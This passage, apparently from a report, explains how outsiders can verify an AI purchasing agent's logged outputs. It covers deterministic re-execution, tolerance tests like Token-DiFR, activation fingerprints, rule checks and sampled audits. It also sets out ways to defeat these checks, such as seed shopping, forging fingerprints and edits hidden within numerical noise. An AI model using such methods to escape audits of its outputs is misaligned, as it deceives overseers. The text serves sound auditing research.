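They tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of problems, using A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The table shows the range across the 12 combinations of model and problem set. LayerCast, the earlier remedy from Yuan and colleagues, calculates in FP32 but leaves the order of addition to the GPU's library.

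| Method | Problems with different text on at least two GPU types |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 31% to 100% |
| LayerCast | 0% to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0% to 0.08% |

ReproFuse failed on only one problem, in which two tokens were exactly tied on the H100. The difference came from attention, which ReproFuse leaves unchanged, and the final answer was the same. The logits matched less often than the text. They were identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% against the H100. A resident with a different GPU could therefore usually expect the same text but not the same logits.

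ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But its matrix multiplications were slower than those of kernels that use the tensor cores, taking 2.4 times as long in a typical decode step and 5.6 times as long in prefill. That is a large slowdown for a busy operator, though perhaps acceptable for the small share of runs that need public checks.

### What the resident needs

Even if a model is deterministic, the resident can't re-run it independently without its weights. This rules out a hosted model, even if its provider guarantees identical answers. A model with open weights may still be too large for the resident to run. In BF16, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB and fits on one GPU, but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model takes 470 GB, so the resident would need at least six 80 GB GPUs just to hold it.

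The library also has to publish the exact input, after its software has filled in every template. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 37.6% of the problems appeared to show differences between GPUs that were actually caused by the new date. A resident who repeats the chair order a week later could be misled in the same way.

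The software must match down to the kernels, the compiler and the settings, including any choices an autotuner made. The simplest way to ensure a match is to supply a complete software package whose hash is in the log. But the resident shouldn't simply trust a package the library built. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returns zeros is deterministic. A dishonest library could likewise publish a program that always favours supplier A, and every re-execution would confirm the order. The resident therefore needs source code that outsiders can inspect and build themselves, and weights whose hash matches the one the model's developer published.

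Finally, the resident needs the same type of GPU, and the same number of them if the library split the model across several. Vosti's guarantee doesn't extend to other hardware, and ReproFuse's tests cover only three Nvidia types. Operators should choose hardware that outsiders can rent and that will still be available when someone questions the run. Otherwise, the resident has to accept small numerical differences and use a tolerance test to decide whether the change in hardware could explain them.

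## Checking a model's output when re-runs differ slightly

Suppose the resident reruns the buying agent on a different type of GPU, and the new output is supplier A, but the log has supplier B. Rounding could have caused the difference if the model was almost tied between the two, or an employee could have edited the answer. An exact comparison cannot distinguish these cases. With a tolerance test, the resident measures the size of the mismatch and compares it with mismatches in honest runs.

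*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) treats the check as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis H₀, the operator followed a published specification of the model, number format, temperature and seed, and any differences come from harmless numerical noise. Under H₁, the operator departed from it, for instance by running a cheaper model. The observer computes a statistic S that grows as the record moves away from what the reference implementation would have produced, and rejects H₀ if S exceeds a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more deviations but leads to more false accusations of honest operators.

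### Token-DiFR

Their main test, Token-DiFR, relies on the way many servers pick tokens. In the Gumbel-Max method, which vLLM uses, the software draws a noise value g_i for every token i in the model's vocabulary. It can do this by taking a random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). It then picks the token with the highest noisy logit,

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

where ℓ_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Over many draws, this selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The seed fixes all the noise values, so two parties with the same seed and the same logits always pick the same token.

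The observer checks each logged token t* in five steps:

1. Generate the noise values from the logged seed.
2. Run the reference implementation on the logged prompt and the logged text before t* to get the logits.
3. Add the noise and find the token with the highest noisy logit. This is the observer's preferred token, t̂.
4. Compute the score δ = z[t̂] − z[t*], which is zero if the two tokens are the same.
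5. Clip the score at a fixed maximum, then average the clipped scores over all tokens to get S.

Take the token with which the buying agent names a supplier, at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Noisy logit | Score if the log has this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 0 |
| B | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The resident's highest-scoring token is A. If the log records B, a difference of just over 0.1 between the library's logits and the resident's would explain it. That is plausible, since Cooper and colleagues measured a median shift of 0.063 in the gap between the top two logits when they changed GPU types. If the log records C, rounding would have to account for a difference of 6.1.

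Clipping stops a few extreme scores from dominating the average. Servers often exclude unlikely tokens before the draw, and if the observer's copy excludes a token that the log contains, that token's score is infinite. The best clipping value depends on the fault. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a good choice could cut the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

### Why one pass is enough

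The resident already has the whole answer, so the model can process it in one pass, as in LLM-42's verifier, and return the logits for every position. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this prefill mode has three to five times the throughput of generation. Qin and colleagues found small differences between the two modes' logits. These would make an exact comparison fail, but they are acceptable here if they stay within the tolerance.

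The resident also avoids the problem that one changed token can make the rest of an answer diverge completely. Each score depends on the logged text before the token, not on a new answer, so a harmless flip from A to B at one position doesn't affect the comparison at the next. This also helps a forger, because if an employee changes one word and lets the model generate the rest, only the changed word can raise the average by more than ordinary noise does.

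### How well it detects deviations

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They varied the type and number of GPUs to produce the noise that occurs without any fault, then introduced faults one at a time. One fault was 4-bit quantization, which saves memory and money by storing each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16.

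The paper reports that over 98% of tokens matched between operator and observer. In the detailed figures, the match was about 99% for the two smaller models but varied more for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was 99.9% on identical hardware, 97% when the answer came from an A100 and the check ran on an H200, and 95% when the answer came from different server software. The share of matching tokens is a poor test by itself. With the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, because at most positions one token is so likely that the seed rarely changes the choice.

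The researchers measure detection with the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty setup scores higher than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC reached 0.9993 with 300 tokens. The headline claim of more than 0.999 rests on this result, but the AUC averages over all thresholds, including some that would flag many honest operators. The next table uses only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is still chance. The honest runs came from a mix of GPU types.

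| Fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The chair order might produce only a few hundred tokens. That is enough to detect the wrong seed and usually enough to detect 4-bit weights, but not an 8-bit cache.

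The temperature change stays at chance because it produces only small scores. If the operator's software chose t* at a temperature of 1.1, then t* had the highest value of ℓ + 1.1g. A little algebra shows that at a temperature of 1.0 its score can be at most

δ ≤ 0.1 × (g[t*] − g[t̂])

A difference of 3 between the noise values would give a score of at most 0.3, but one token in a thousand in the honest answers from the A100 scored above 4. The hardware noise therefore hides the temperature change. When the observer used the same GPU type and server software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

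Cross-entropy, a simpler statistic, did detect the temperature change on mixed hardware. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the reference model gives each logged token, and it requires no seed. But an operator can manipulate it easily. Quantization slightly lowers the probability that the reference model gives the logged tokens, and lowering the temperature raises it, so the two effects can cancel. When Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature this way, cross-entropy performed near chance at detecting the quantized model, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

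Researchers also tested Token-DiFR on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise term and so the need for a shared seed. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's to those of an 8-bit version, as each company had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that the specification differs, but not whether the operator cheated. A low score doesn't prove that a company always runs the proper model, because a dishonest company could run it only for requests at temperature zero.

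### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A faulty model usually picks the same tokens as the correct model, so tokens carry little information about which model ran. The faulty model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to its logits, differ from the correct model's at every token. An operator can log a compressed copy of the activations as a fingerprint, and the observer can compare it with the activations from a rerun.

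*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of the same name that takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial that fits in 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for all the last-layer activations of those 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. The observer recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. The check fails if more than 38 do, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

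In honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the prompt was altered, and at least 125 when a different model was used. Ong and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Prime Intellect, report 100% accuracy. However, they chose the thresholds after looking at the honest errors, so those runs were expected to produce no false alarms. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect.

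Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, uses a random projection. Both sides generate the same random matrix P from a shared seed and multiply the activations a by it, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The score is the distance between the two results:

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Activation-DiFR uses the observer's copy of the activations. It detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed 300. Detecting an 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens. Activation-DiFR also needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

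Fingerprints show that the model produces certain activations when it processes a text, but not that it wrote the text. This matters a great deal for the chair order, because an employee could replace A with B in the buying agent's answer, run the correct model over the edited text and log a fingerprint that the resident's rerun would match. Ong and colleagues concede that an operator could similarly let a small model write the answer and use the large one only to compute the fingerprint. In tests of Activation-DiFR, detection of a wrong seed or a wrong temperature stayed near chance when the false-alarm rate had to be below 1%.

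Fingerprints therefore suit a customer who suspects a provider of saving money with a quantized model better, because the provider would have to run the full model anyway to produce valid fingerprints. The resident, who suspects someone of changing the answer, needs Token-DiFR. An operator can log what both methods need, but has to start logging fingerprints before the run, whereas Token-DiFR works on any log that has the exact input, the output tokens and the sampling settings.

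Token-DiFR requires the observer to know how the server picks tokens. Some servers use a different method to turn the seed into a choice, and Karvonen and colleagues give another score for those. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, so the log would need extra fields to show what happened to each token. The researchers sketch a check for this case but haven't tested it.

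### Testing a hosted model by its answers

If the library uses a hosted model, the resident cannot run either kind of test without the model's weights. An outsider can still send the service the same prompt many times and compare the distribution of its answers with a reference distribution.

The model equality test of Gao, Liang and Guestrin compares a model's answers with a reference set from a trusted copy of the weights. It measures whether answers resemble others from the same source more than those from the other source. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the test used about ten samples per prompt and detected the distortions tested with a median power of 77.4%, so it missed a typical one nearly a quarter of the time. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites the team's finding that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible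 with the published weights. It then studies whether a model can be identified from a cheaper sample, the distribution of its one-token answers to trivial prompts.

Small changes to a model are harder to detect from its outputs alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple text classifier to the answers Gao and colleagues had released. The classifier separated quantized versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than chance for the 8-billion-parameter model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on outputs often fail against an operator who substitutes models in realistic ways.

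If the provider keeps its weights secret, there is no trusted copy to sample from. *From Models to Services* points out that an outsider can then compare the service only with its own earlier answers, which reveals that it has changed but not which model it runs. Even a trusted copy would not settle the chair order, because a distribution test examines how a service behaves over many requests, and forging a single answer leaves that distribution unchanged.

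### Who decides what counts as noise

The threshold comes from honest runs, so someone must decide which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on Hugging Face's software as one of their correct setups, but its scores differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache's did. They left it out of the main comparison, and when they included it, the 8-bit cache also became hard to detect.

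As a practical shortcut, they also suggest deliberately running the reference with an 8-bit cache and accepting any deviation up to that size. *IMMACULATE* (2026), another auditing method, treats 8-bit computation as an attack when the operator has promised 16-bit. Both approaches are reasonable, but an operator who saves similar amounts of computing resources could pass one audit and fail the other. The published specification should therefore state which shortcuts the operator may take.

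An auditor can't simply reuse one model's threshold for another. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, reran 250 honest responses from each of four models with the same seeds. Depending on the model, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one difference. These rates did not correspond to model size, so the researchers recommend calibrating each combination of model and server software separately.

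*TAO* (2025) also favours thresholds measured from honest runs, and sets them for the individual operations inside a model. The alternative is to calculate the largest rounding error theoretically possible, which protects honest operators but gives very loose limits. Up to 2.4% of deliberate attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded under the theoretical limits, while none succeeded under the measured ones, even when the researchers made them three times as wide.

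The operator shouldn't set the threshold for acceptable differences alone. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026, of the company Genupixel) describes a scheme in which each agent's certificate declares how repeatable its outputs are, and an observer flags only deviations beyond that level. Zhou found a 5.8-fold spread in repeatability across nine models, so a single limit would not work for all of them. But a library that declared unusually low repeatability for its agent would have more room to alter the record, so the resident needs to see the calibration runs or repeat them.

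Repeated checks cause another problem. If each check has a 1% chance of accusing an honest library, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of at least one false accusation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues prevent this with a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After every response, the observer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a suspiciously large mismatch and 0 otherwise, and q is an upper estimate of how often such responses occur in honest runs. The observer fixes λ before seeing the response. With q = 0.05 and λ = 4, a suspicious response multiplies the evidence by 4.8 and an ordinary one by 0.8. In honest runs the average factor is at most 1, so the chance that the total ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, no matter how long the checks continue. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of q brings the overall false-alarm rate to at most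 1%. These limits hold only while the prompts, the model and the server software stay like those in the calibration runs.

### One altered word

The averages in these tests are suited to detecting faults that affect a whole run, but the resident cares about one word. Suppose the log has C in place of A in an answer of 300 tokens. That token's score of 6.1 adds only 0.02 to the average. In the genuine answers that Karvonen and colleagues generated on an A100 and checked on an H200, the average score was itself about 0.02. If the scores were independent, their spread would make averages over 300 tokens vary by about 0.014, so the forgery would be hard to detect.

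The resident should instead look at the token that names the supplier. About one honest token in a thousand scored above 4 on the mismatched GPUs, and on matching hardware only one in ten thousand scored above 0.9. A further 0.1% or less of honest tokens had infinite scores in these runs. A score of 6.1 on the supplier token would therefore be strong evidence of a false record, especially on matching hardware. The resident has to pick the token before seeing the scores, because a long honest log will contain a few high scores.

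If the log records B, the score of 0.1 does not prove that anyone changed the output, because more than one in a hundred honest tokens scored higher on the mismatched GPUs. An employee who favours supplier B can therefore change the answer whenever the model is almost tied, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for honest noise will miss any single change. The pattern might show over many purchases. If rounding is equally likely to tip a tie either way, 20 mismatches that all favour B would happen by chance about once in a million times.

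### An operator who picks the seed

Token-DiFR takes the logged seed as given, so it can't detect an operator who tries seeds until one produces the answer they want. With the logits in the example, that would take two or three attempts for B and about 650 for C. Either record would score zero, which is better than the scores of some honest records.

The sampling settings limit this search. A common filter keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Here it would remove C, so no seed could produce it. At a temperature of zero the seed has no effect, but the operator could still try different wordings of the prompt.

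An operator that derives the seed from a public number can still choose between seeds if it can draw more than once. If the formula includes a hash of the prompt and the public number is already known, adding a space to the prompt produces a new seed. The library should therefore send a witness a commitment to the prompt first, then take the seed from a public number released afterwards. It could still abandon a run it didn't like and start again, but the witness would hold a commitment for every attempt. The agent has to wait for the number each time, so a library might use this method only for the step that chooses the supplier.

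## Recomputing the rule check instead of the model

The tests so far are meant to establish that the model chose supplier A. For that, the resident needs the model's weights, or at least many of its answers, and a way to tell forgery from noise. The library can avoid most of this by treating an order as valid only if a deterministic rule permits it. The buying agent may then decide by any means, including a hosted model that no outsider can run, and the resident only has to check that the rule permits the order, which anyone can do from published inputs.

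*Faramesh* treats such a decision as a function of three inputs:

d = f(a, P, S)

Here a is the proposed action in a standard form, P is the policy, and S is the state, meaning the facts that the policy refers to. For the chair order, S contains the approved-supplier list, the quotes and any staff approvals. The purchasing rule is

permit = (supplier is on the list) and (quotes ≥ 3) and (total ≤ 1,500 or staff approved)

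Supplier A is on the list, there are three quotes, and 30 × 41 = 1,230 euros is under the limit, so the result is "permit". An order for 40 chairs would cost 1,640 euros and would be refused unless the log held a staff approval. If the library stores prices in whole cents, the arithmetic is exact and every computer gets the same result. The check is also fast. The company that developed *Faramesh* measured a median of 0.94 milliseconds for evaluating the policy on an Apple M1 computer with 256 policies loaded.

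In exchange, the resident can't detect a swap between two approved suppliers, such as A and B. A stricter rule can catch more of these swaps. If the order must go to the cheapest of the three quotes, only A is allowed, so a swap to B fails the check. But such a rule leaves the agent so little to decide that a spreadsheet could place the order instead. The rule check therefore gives the most protection when the library has little need for the agent's judgement.

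The resident also needs the P and S that applied when the agent acted. A *Faramesh* record contains hashes of the action and the state, the policy version, the decision, the time and a link to the previous record. The resident can't evaluate the rule from a hash of the state, so the library has to publish the actual approved list.

Some rules need a longer history. To stop the agent from splitting a purchase into two orders of 900 euros, the library could limit the total for each supplier to 1,500 euros over 30 days. S then has to include earlier orders, and the second order fails because it brings the total to 1,800 euros, which is over the limit. If the log omits the first order, the second passes the resident's check.

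### Facts signed by someone else

When the library supplies every input, it can make a forbidden order pass by inventing a quote. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes taking the inputs from separate sources, as a pharmacist relies on a doctor's licence that somebody else issued. An action goes through four steps:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A gatekeeper program returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the facts it requires.
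2. The agent collects each fact from a different source. The source signs the fact together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The gatekeeper verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that no fact is missing, and evaluates the rule. It refuses unless the rule permits the action.
4. If the rule permits the action, the gatekeeper either carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It logs the decision with the signed facts.

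In one of his worked examples, an agent tries to release new software. The rule allows the release only if all tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two people approved the change and left no comment unresolved, and a security scan found no serious weakness. The testing, review and scanning services each sign their own results. Anyone with the log can verify the signatures and evaluate the rule again.

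For the chairs, each supplier would sign its quote and the town's finance office would sign the approved list. The identifier stops the agent from reusing last year's quotes. The library can no longer invent a fact unless it controls the source's key, so the sources must be independent of the library as well as of one another.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature doesn't make a fact true. Suppose supplier A owns the companies behind quotes B and C and sets their prices higher than its own. All three signatures are valid, the rule permits the order, and every resident who repeats the calculation gets the same result, but the library has bought chairs without competition. Residents can discover this only from evidence outside the calculation, such as a company register.

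Facts can also change between the check and the action. If the finance office signs the list at 12:00 with an expiry time of 12:05, and removes supplier A at 12:02, an order placed with supplier A at 12:04 still passes the check. A shorter expiry time reduces the risk but makes the agent collect evidence more often. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but reports no measurements of this extra work.

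### JustAct

A single gatekeeper has to know every rule that applies, which is hard when several organisations each have their own rules and keep some of them confidential. In *JustAct*, Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025) describe a framework in which no participant needs to know all the rules. Whoever acts must attach enough policy information to show that the action is allowed.

The framework has five basic parts:

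- A policy is a set of logical rules from which software derives facts. If the software derives the fact "error", the policy is invalid.
- A message is a policy with the name of its author.
- A statement is a message that its author has issued. Statements accumulate, and nobody can take one back.
- An agreement is a message that the participants have jointly put into force. They can replace it, but all of them must know which agreements currently apply.
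- An action names the agent that takes it (the actor), one agreement as its basis, and any other messages the actor chooses to include. The software adds a note of the actor's identity. The basis, the note and the chosen messages together form the payload.

An action is permitted if it meets three conditions:

permitted = valid and sourced and based

It is valid if the policies in the payload, taken together, don't produce "error". It is sourced if the author of each message in the payload really stated it. It is based if the agreement it names is in force when the actor acts.

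In the chair purchase, the agreement could contain the rule "error if an order goes to a supplier that the finance office has not approved". The buying agent's payload would include this agreement, the finance office's approval of A, the three quotes and the order. Without the approval, the payload would produce "error". Supplier A can't replace the approval with its own statement that it is approved, because the software attaches the author's name to each statement. The statement would become "supplier A says A is approved", which doesn't satisfy the rule.

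### Why every observer gets the same verdict

Validity depends only on the payload, so messages outside it have no effect, including any the observer has never seen. Slick, the prototype's policy language, always gives the same result for the same policy. The prototype stops after 30,000 reasoning steps and treats any policy that needs more as invalid, so an actor can't stall an audit with endless rules.

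A sourced action can't become unsourced either, because statements never disappear. Only the agreements can change, which is why all participants must keep the same list of them. Two observers with the same payload and agreements therefore reach the same verdict. An actor also knows that no later statement can turn a permitted action into a violation.

Esterhuyse and colleagues checked the framework's theorems with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their proofs do not cover the part of Slick that derives facts from rules, so that part depends on ordinary software being correct.

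Because past permissions are stable, the library's buying agent could use an approval after the finance office has withdrawn it. Suppose the finance office states in January that A is approved and in March that it no longer is. In April, the buying agent can put the January statement in its payload and leave out the one from March, and the order is still valid, sourced and based. To make the removal binding, the participants have to change the agreement, for instance by putting the approved list in it, because a ban works in JustAct only if the actor can't leave it out.

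### The hospital example

Esterhuyse and colleagues tested the framework by rebuilding Brane, an existing system for processing medical data across organisations. Two participants in the example are the Dutch hospital St. Antonius and the research institute SURF. Both are real, but the researchers invented their behaviour and the users Amy and Dan.

Amy, a data scientist, wants to know how many patients the St. Antonius hospital has. SURF states that it provides a program for counting entries. St. Antonius states that it offers and controls its 2024 patient records. Amy states the task of running SURF's program on those records. Under the agreement, everyone who controls an input must authorise the agent that reads it. Whoever controls an input also controls any data derived from it.

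St. Antonius decides to run the count itself because the records are sensitive and the work is small. It publishes an authorisation but not these reasons. The authorisation's payload contains the agreement, SURF's statement, Amy's task and two statements by the hospital. From these, any observer can work out that the hospital may read the records and write the resulting number.

Amy now wants to read that number. It comes from the patient records, so she needs the hospital's authorisation again. The software would let her act without it, but every observer would find that the action was prohibited, so she waits. The hospital decides privately that a total reveals nothing sensitive, and states that Amy may read it. She adds this statement to her payload and reads the number.

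Dan states that he controls the patient records, but his claim has no effect because no one has a reason to put it in a payload. St. Antonius makes its claim in the same statement that offers the records, so anyone who wants to use the records has to include that claim too.

The participants later replace the agreement so that SURF gains control over its counting program and the hospital can mark a result as not sensitive. Earlier actions remain permitted, because observers judge them by the agreement in force at the time. When an administrator suspects a leak, they empty the list of agreements, and no new action is permitted until they restore it.

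Reasons can stay private only if they are not part of the payload. In another scenario, the hospital gives SURF a statement that names three patients, so that SURF can confirm their consent before acting. SURF and anyone who audits the action have to read the names. SURF can also forward the statement to Dan without breaking any JustAct rule. So "every observer" means every observer who has the payload, and members of the public often won't have it.

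The prototype ran scripted agents with one central data store, so it did not test a network of organisations that distrust one another. It recorded violations without preventing them. Esterhuyse and colleagues did not measure how long an actor needs to find a suitable set of statements, which could require a large search. The actor does this search, which helps public auditing because the observer only has to evaluate the finished payload. JustAct also can't express a duty to act. If supplier A took the library's money and never delivered the chairs, it would not have broken any JustAct policy.

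### The Combined Evidence Protocol

JustAct lets the participants choose their agreements. In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) asks how outsiders can hold the owner of a marketplace or a consortium to its own published admission rules. His company, CryptoKRI, sells MolTrust, an identity service for agents, and runs its registry, so he is describing his own product. He published the work in May and revised it in June.

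His proposal, the Combined Evidence Protocol, tests five conditions about the relying parties, the organisations that depend on the marketplace's or consortium's rules. All five must hold at once.

| Condition | Test network | Production target |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum waiting period, with no valid public veto | 31 days | 31 days |
| Minimum number of relying parties that pass a filter for fake identities | 11 | 101 |
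| Minimum number of independent clusters of relying parties | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum voting weight of one party | 10% | 10% |
| Maximum share of one cluster | 34% | 33% |

A headcount alone would be easy to manipulate, because one person could register 101 identities. Under the combined test, that person would also have to pass the filter, spread the identities over four clusters, stay under both caps and avoid a veto for 31 days.

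The software forms clusters from endorsements, not from what the parties say about themselves. It puts two parties in one cluster if their endorsers overlap by at least 0.8. The overlap is the number of endorsers they share divided by the number of endorsers either party has. Two parties with nine endorsers each, eight of them shared, have an overlap of 8/10 and count as one cluster. If an attacker creates two fake parties with nine endorsers each but only six shared, the overlap is 6/12 and the software doesn't link them directly. Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested the 0.8 threshold under attack.

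Whoever measures these conditions could misreport them. Kroehl calls this the oracle problem and addresses it by letting anyone do the measuring. The protocol puts the data in permanent public storage and posts the data's Merkle root and location on several blockchains. An observer downloads the data, checks it against the root, removes parties that fail the filter, forms the clusters and evaluates the conditions. Kroehl compares this to optimistic rollups, blockchain systems in which anyone can recompute a published result and challenge it.

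Recomputing the rule check solves only part of the problem. The calculation uses each party's trust score and the result of the fake-identity filter, both produced by the company's registry. An observer can confirm that the registry's numbers meet the thresholds, but would also need the formulas and all the raw records behind the numbers to confirm that they are correct. The list of vetoes is part of the same data, so the test of the waiting period can pass if whoever compiles the list leaves one out. The party that cast the veto could expose the omission if it kept a signed receipt.

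The five conditions measure how many organisations have adopted a convention and how widely the voting weight is spread, which also doesn't answer the question Kroehl starts from. None of them takes an admission decision as an input, so the result would be the same if a marketplace turned away an agent that met all its published rules. To detect that, an observer would need to run an ordinary rule check on the agent's application, the rules and the decision. MolTrust's existing service is closer to this, because it signs verdicts on whether a request falls within the agent's written authorisation.

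Most of the protocol exists only as a specification:

| Part | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registry that issues credentials and signs verdicts | Running since March, with dozens of agents |
| Calculation of the five conditions | Works with the test-network thresholds |
| Production thresholds | Chosen, but not yet posted on several blockchains |
| Registry of relying parties and their clusters | Not built |
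| Recomputation by anyone | Planned; the first verifiers would work under contract |

The contracts exist because the data identify the relying parties. Kroehl plans to replace the contracts with zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that the calculation is correct without revealing the data. Until then, the company's contracts would determine who can check the calculation, so checking would not be open to "anyone".

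### Vague rules and the people who write them

A program can't check a rule like "get good value for the town" as written. Esterhuyse and colleagues note that lawmakers sometimes leave a term open on purpose, so a judge can interpret it in a particular dispute. The library has three ways to make such a rule computable, each with a drawback.

The library can replace a vague term such as "good value" with a number, such as the lowest of three quotes. The check is then exact, but the agent has to buy the cheapest chairs even if they break within a year. The library could instead require the head librarian to sign a statement that the order is good value. The resident can then confirm that she signed it, but not that she was right. If a language model made the judgement instead, the resident would have to re-run that model and face all the difficulties the rule check was supposed to avoid.

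Whoever writes the rule can still use it to favour someone. Suppose the library requires every chair supplier to have a showroom within two kilometres, and only supplier A has one. Every order to A passes the check, and every recomputation confirms that result. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the choice of the right rule to the organisation, and Kroehl says his protocol makes the use of authority auditable without transferring that authority.

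The library can at least give a witness a hash of the rule before it asks for quotes. The resident then knows that nobody wrote the showroom requirement after seeing the offers. The town council still has to judge whether the requirement is fair. But because the rule has to be explicit enough for a program to evaluate, the resident can see what to object to.

### Rule checks on blockchains

Some blockchains already work this way for payments. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, and every computer that fully verifies the chain runs it and must get the same result. A library could keep its money in a contract that pays only listed suppliers, and at most 1,500 euros at a time. The agent could use any model to propose a payment, and all those computers would repeat the check before the money moved.

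*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works on connecting agents to blockchains and describes the same division between an agent whose output varies and a contract whose execution doesn't. Algithami also points out that nobody can reverse a mistaken payment once it is final, and proposes, as part of a research agenda, a standard "Policy Decision Record" that would let others audit how a system applied its rules to an agent's transaction. A contract can't read a supplier's website, so somebody has to supply the quotes, just as for the library's own rule check.

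ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number, an owner and a link to a description. The reputation registry stores feedback from the agent's clients. The validation registry is for checks of the agent's work, so it is the closest of the three to independent recomputation.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, whose owners registered them all within eight hours on 29 January 2026. Liu reports that the validation registry was not yet populated about 69 days later. A stranger could therefore look up who owned an agent, but not whether anyone had checked its work.

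The other two registries contained little that would help with an audit. Of the 10,000 agents, 2,144 had a link to a description, and only 72 of these links led to one that a program could read. Without a description, an observer doesn't know what the agent was supposed to do. The reputation registry held 980 pieces of feedback on 628 agents. A single address had submitted 645 pieces of this feedback, mostly under tags for trust and for whether the agent was running. Liu concludes that a few automated monitoring services produced most of the early feedback.

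These figures cover only the earliest agents, and owners had registered many of these in bulk. Kroehl reports that a scanner tracking the standard had indexed 44,355 registered agents by June, but he does not say how many of them had had any work validated.

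## Cutting the cost with sampled audits and disputes

Anyone can afford to run the rule check, but it can't reveal a swap between two approved suppliers. Re-execution can, but every observer has to pay to repeat it. Suppose the library's agents make 10,000 model calls a month, and rerunning one call takes 18 seconds on a GPU that rents for 3 euros an hour. Checking the whole month takes a resident 50 hours of GPU time, which costs 150 euros. If a hundred residents trust neither the library nor one another, they spend 15,000 euros in total.

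Having another model read the log can also take a lot of compute. Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's team repeatedly asked OpenAI for higher usage limits during the Hugging Face investigation. The limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Observers can spend far less if they check a random sample, or if they accept results by default and re-execute only what somebody disputes.

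### What a random sample finds

The log holds the exact input of every model call, so a resident can rerun call 7,312 without rerunning the ones before it. If a share f of the calls is wrong, n independent random checks miss all of the wrong ones with probability

(1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. The 300 checks take an hour and a half and cost 4.50 euros. They would work just as well on a log of a million calls, as long as 1% of the calls were wrong.

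Rare faults are much harder to find. If one of 10,000 calls is wrong and the resident checks a 1% sample, the resident will miss it 99% of the time. The next table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong call, if the resident never checks the same call twice.

| Wrong calls among 10,000 | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
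| 1 | 9,500 |

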